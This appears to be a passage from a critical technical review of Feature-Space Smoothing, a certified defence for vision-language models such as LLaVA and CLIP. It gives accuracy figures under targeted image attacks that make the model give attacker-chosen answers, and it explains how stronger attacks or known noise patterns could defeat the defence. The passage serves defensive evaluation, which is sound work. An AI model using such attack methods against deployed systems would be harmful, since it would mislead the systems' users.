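The feature cosine bound covers the image encoder but not LLaVA's answers, because the language model that processes the encoder's features could still respond differently to a small change in them. Xia and colleagues considered certifying the generated text too resource-intensive and difficult, so they measured accuracy under three attacks instead. M-Attack, FOA and AttackVLM are all designed to make the model give an answer chosen by the attacker.

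| LLaVA image classification, σ = 0.25 | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.2% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Smoothing only | 66.2% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| Smoothing and denoiser | 70.6% | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| Smoothing and mapper | 70.4% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Smoothing and both parts | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.0% |

Smoothing alone brought most of the improvement. Adding either part alone contributed about four to six more points, but adding both contributed 17 to 19, so each seems to work better with the other. The denoiser did not have the lead over the mapper that it had in the ImageNet test, perhaps because the noise here was half as strong. The paper's text gives 89.8% for M-Attack with both parts, while both of its tables give 84.8%. The higher figure is the accuracy under Gaussian noise, so the text is probably wrong.

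These attacks can reach an ℓ2 norm of about 24. At σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noisy copies, the proof cannot guarantee a feature radius above 0.63, so an attack can be almost 40 times as large as the largest guarantee. Because the proof does not cover attacks of that size, the good results depend on how well these particular attacks work.

When Xia and colleagues doubled the limit on changes to each image value from 16 to 32 of 255 levels, accuracy under FOA with the ordinary encoder and both parts fell from 87.2% to 35.2%. The share of images for which the attacker obtained the chosen answer rose from 0.2% to 24.2%. FARE did better at the higher limit, with 48.4% accuracy. A developer who had tested only the lower limit would have chosen the ordinary encoder and expected far better protection.

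*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) reports a proven minimum robustness for a fixed-noise version of its defense for spoken dialogue systems and, separately, the measured robustness of a trained version. The measured robustness extends much further than the proven minimum.

Another weakness of the ImageNet attacks is that they targeted the feature rather than the class. In the cat example, the feature lies at 30° and the boundary with "dog" is at 45°. Rotating the feature by 60° to −30° cuts its cosine similarity with the clean feature to 0.5, but the answer is still "cat". Rotating it by 16° the other way, to 46°, leaves a similarity of 0.96 and changes the answer. Minimising cosine similarity therefore favours the first rotation.

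This may be one reason why accuracy hardly changed as the attack limit rose from 0.5 to 16. With both parts, CLIP's accuracy under projected gradient descent fell only from 86.4% to 85.6%. A large enough limit lets an attacker replace the photograph with one of another class, so accuracy must eventually collapse. If it stays almost flat, the attack may be too weak. A stronger test would attack the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and average the attack's gradients over many noisy copies to reduce the effect of random noise. The LLaVA tests gave the attacker full access to the encoder and the added parts, but kept the attacks' original settings, which were chosen for ordinary models.

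A model can still misclassify images when the attacker's success rate is low. Under M-Attack, the repaired LLaVA gave the attacker's answer for 0.2% of images but misclassified another 15%. Feature similarity can also mislead, because in these tests it compares attacked and clean features from the same encoder. An encoder can be stable and still produce features that work poorly with the language model. With both parts, TeCoA had higher similarity under M-Attack than the ordinary encoder (0.790 versus 0.590) but lower accuracy (70.6% versus 84.8%).

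An early version of the paper, which used a diffusion denoiser and four noisy copies, reported LLaVA caption accuracy of 82%, 87% and 89% under the three attacks. The current version, which uses a small U-Net and eight copies, reports 63%, 65% and 71%. Classification accuracy fell by only one to six points between the versions. The larger denoiser may have preserved details that are needed for captioning but not for identifying broad classes, though other changes between the versions could also have contributed.

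For questions about images, all nine accuracies under attack with smoothing and all nine attacker success rates are identical in the two versions, though the feature similarities differ. Such agreement would be surprising if Xia and colleagues had repeated the question tests with the new denoiser, so the accuracies and success rates may come from the old one.

### Serving with eight copies

The certificate describes the exact average over infinitely many noisy copies, whereas a working system uses only a few. In the LLaVA captioning timings given earlier, which Xia and colleagues measured on one RTX A6000 workstation graphics card, each copy after the first adds only about 0.05 seconds, because the system repeats the denoiser, encoder and mapper but writes the caption once. At that rate, certifying with 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes per image, which is practical for a test set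 but not for every request.

The accuracy lost by using only eight copies depends on how spread out the noisy features are. CLIP's average feature radius of 0.455 at σ = 0.5 corresponds to a score of about 0.94. At that score, the average of eight copies is typically within 10° of the exact average, compared with 28° for one copy and 4° for 64. An error of 10° will rarely affect a classifier that tolerates a rotation of 27°. The caption example allowed less than 4°, so sampling error alone could break its guarantee, even with 64 copies and no attack, although the answer would usually stay the same.

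The system should draw new noise for each request and keep it secret. Reusing the same eight noise patterns would make the answers repeatable, but it would also turn the smoothed encoder into an ordinary fixed network. An attacker who knew the patterns could search for a perturbation that works against those eight patterns, and the proof would not apply.

### A checklist for a repaired model

No independent group appears to have replicated Feature-Space Smoothing yet, and Xia and colleagues promise to release their code only on publication. Developers who want to use it, or a similar repair, should therefore run their own tests:

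1. Measure base accuracy and smoothed accuracy on the same clean images, using the number of noisy copies planned for service. Label every "clean" result with the noise level and whether averaging was on.
2. Count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, overall and for each class. Twenty losses and twenty gains leave accuracy unchanged but still affect forty images.
3. Repeat the test with no added parts, with each part alone and with both. Include smoothed accuracy, not just certified accuracy at positive radii.
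4. Calculate Ŝ on the vector that the system will actually average, and check that no radius exceeds σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ). At any given attack size, certified accuracy should not exceed accuracy under attack.
5. Use lower confidence limits for all certificates, and look separately at the images with the narrowest margins.
6. Attack the complete system, including its final answer, and raise the attack limit until accuracy collapses.
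7. Ask someone outside the project to repeat the main result from the released code, on images that played no part in training or in choosing σ.
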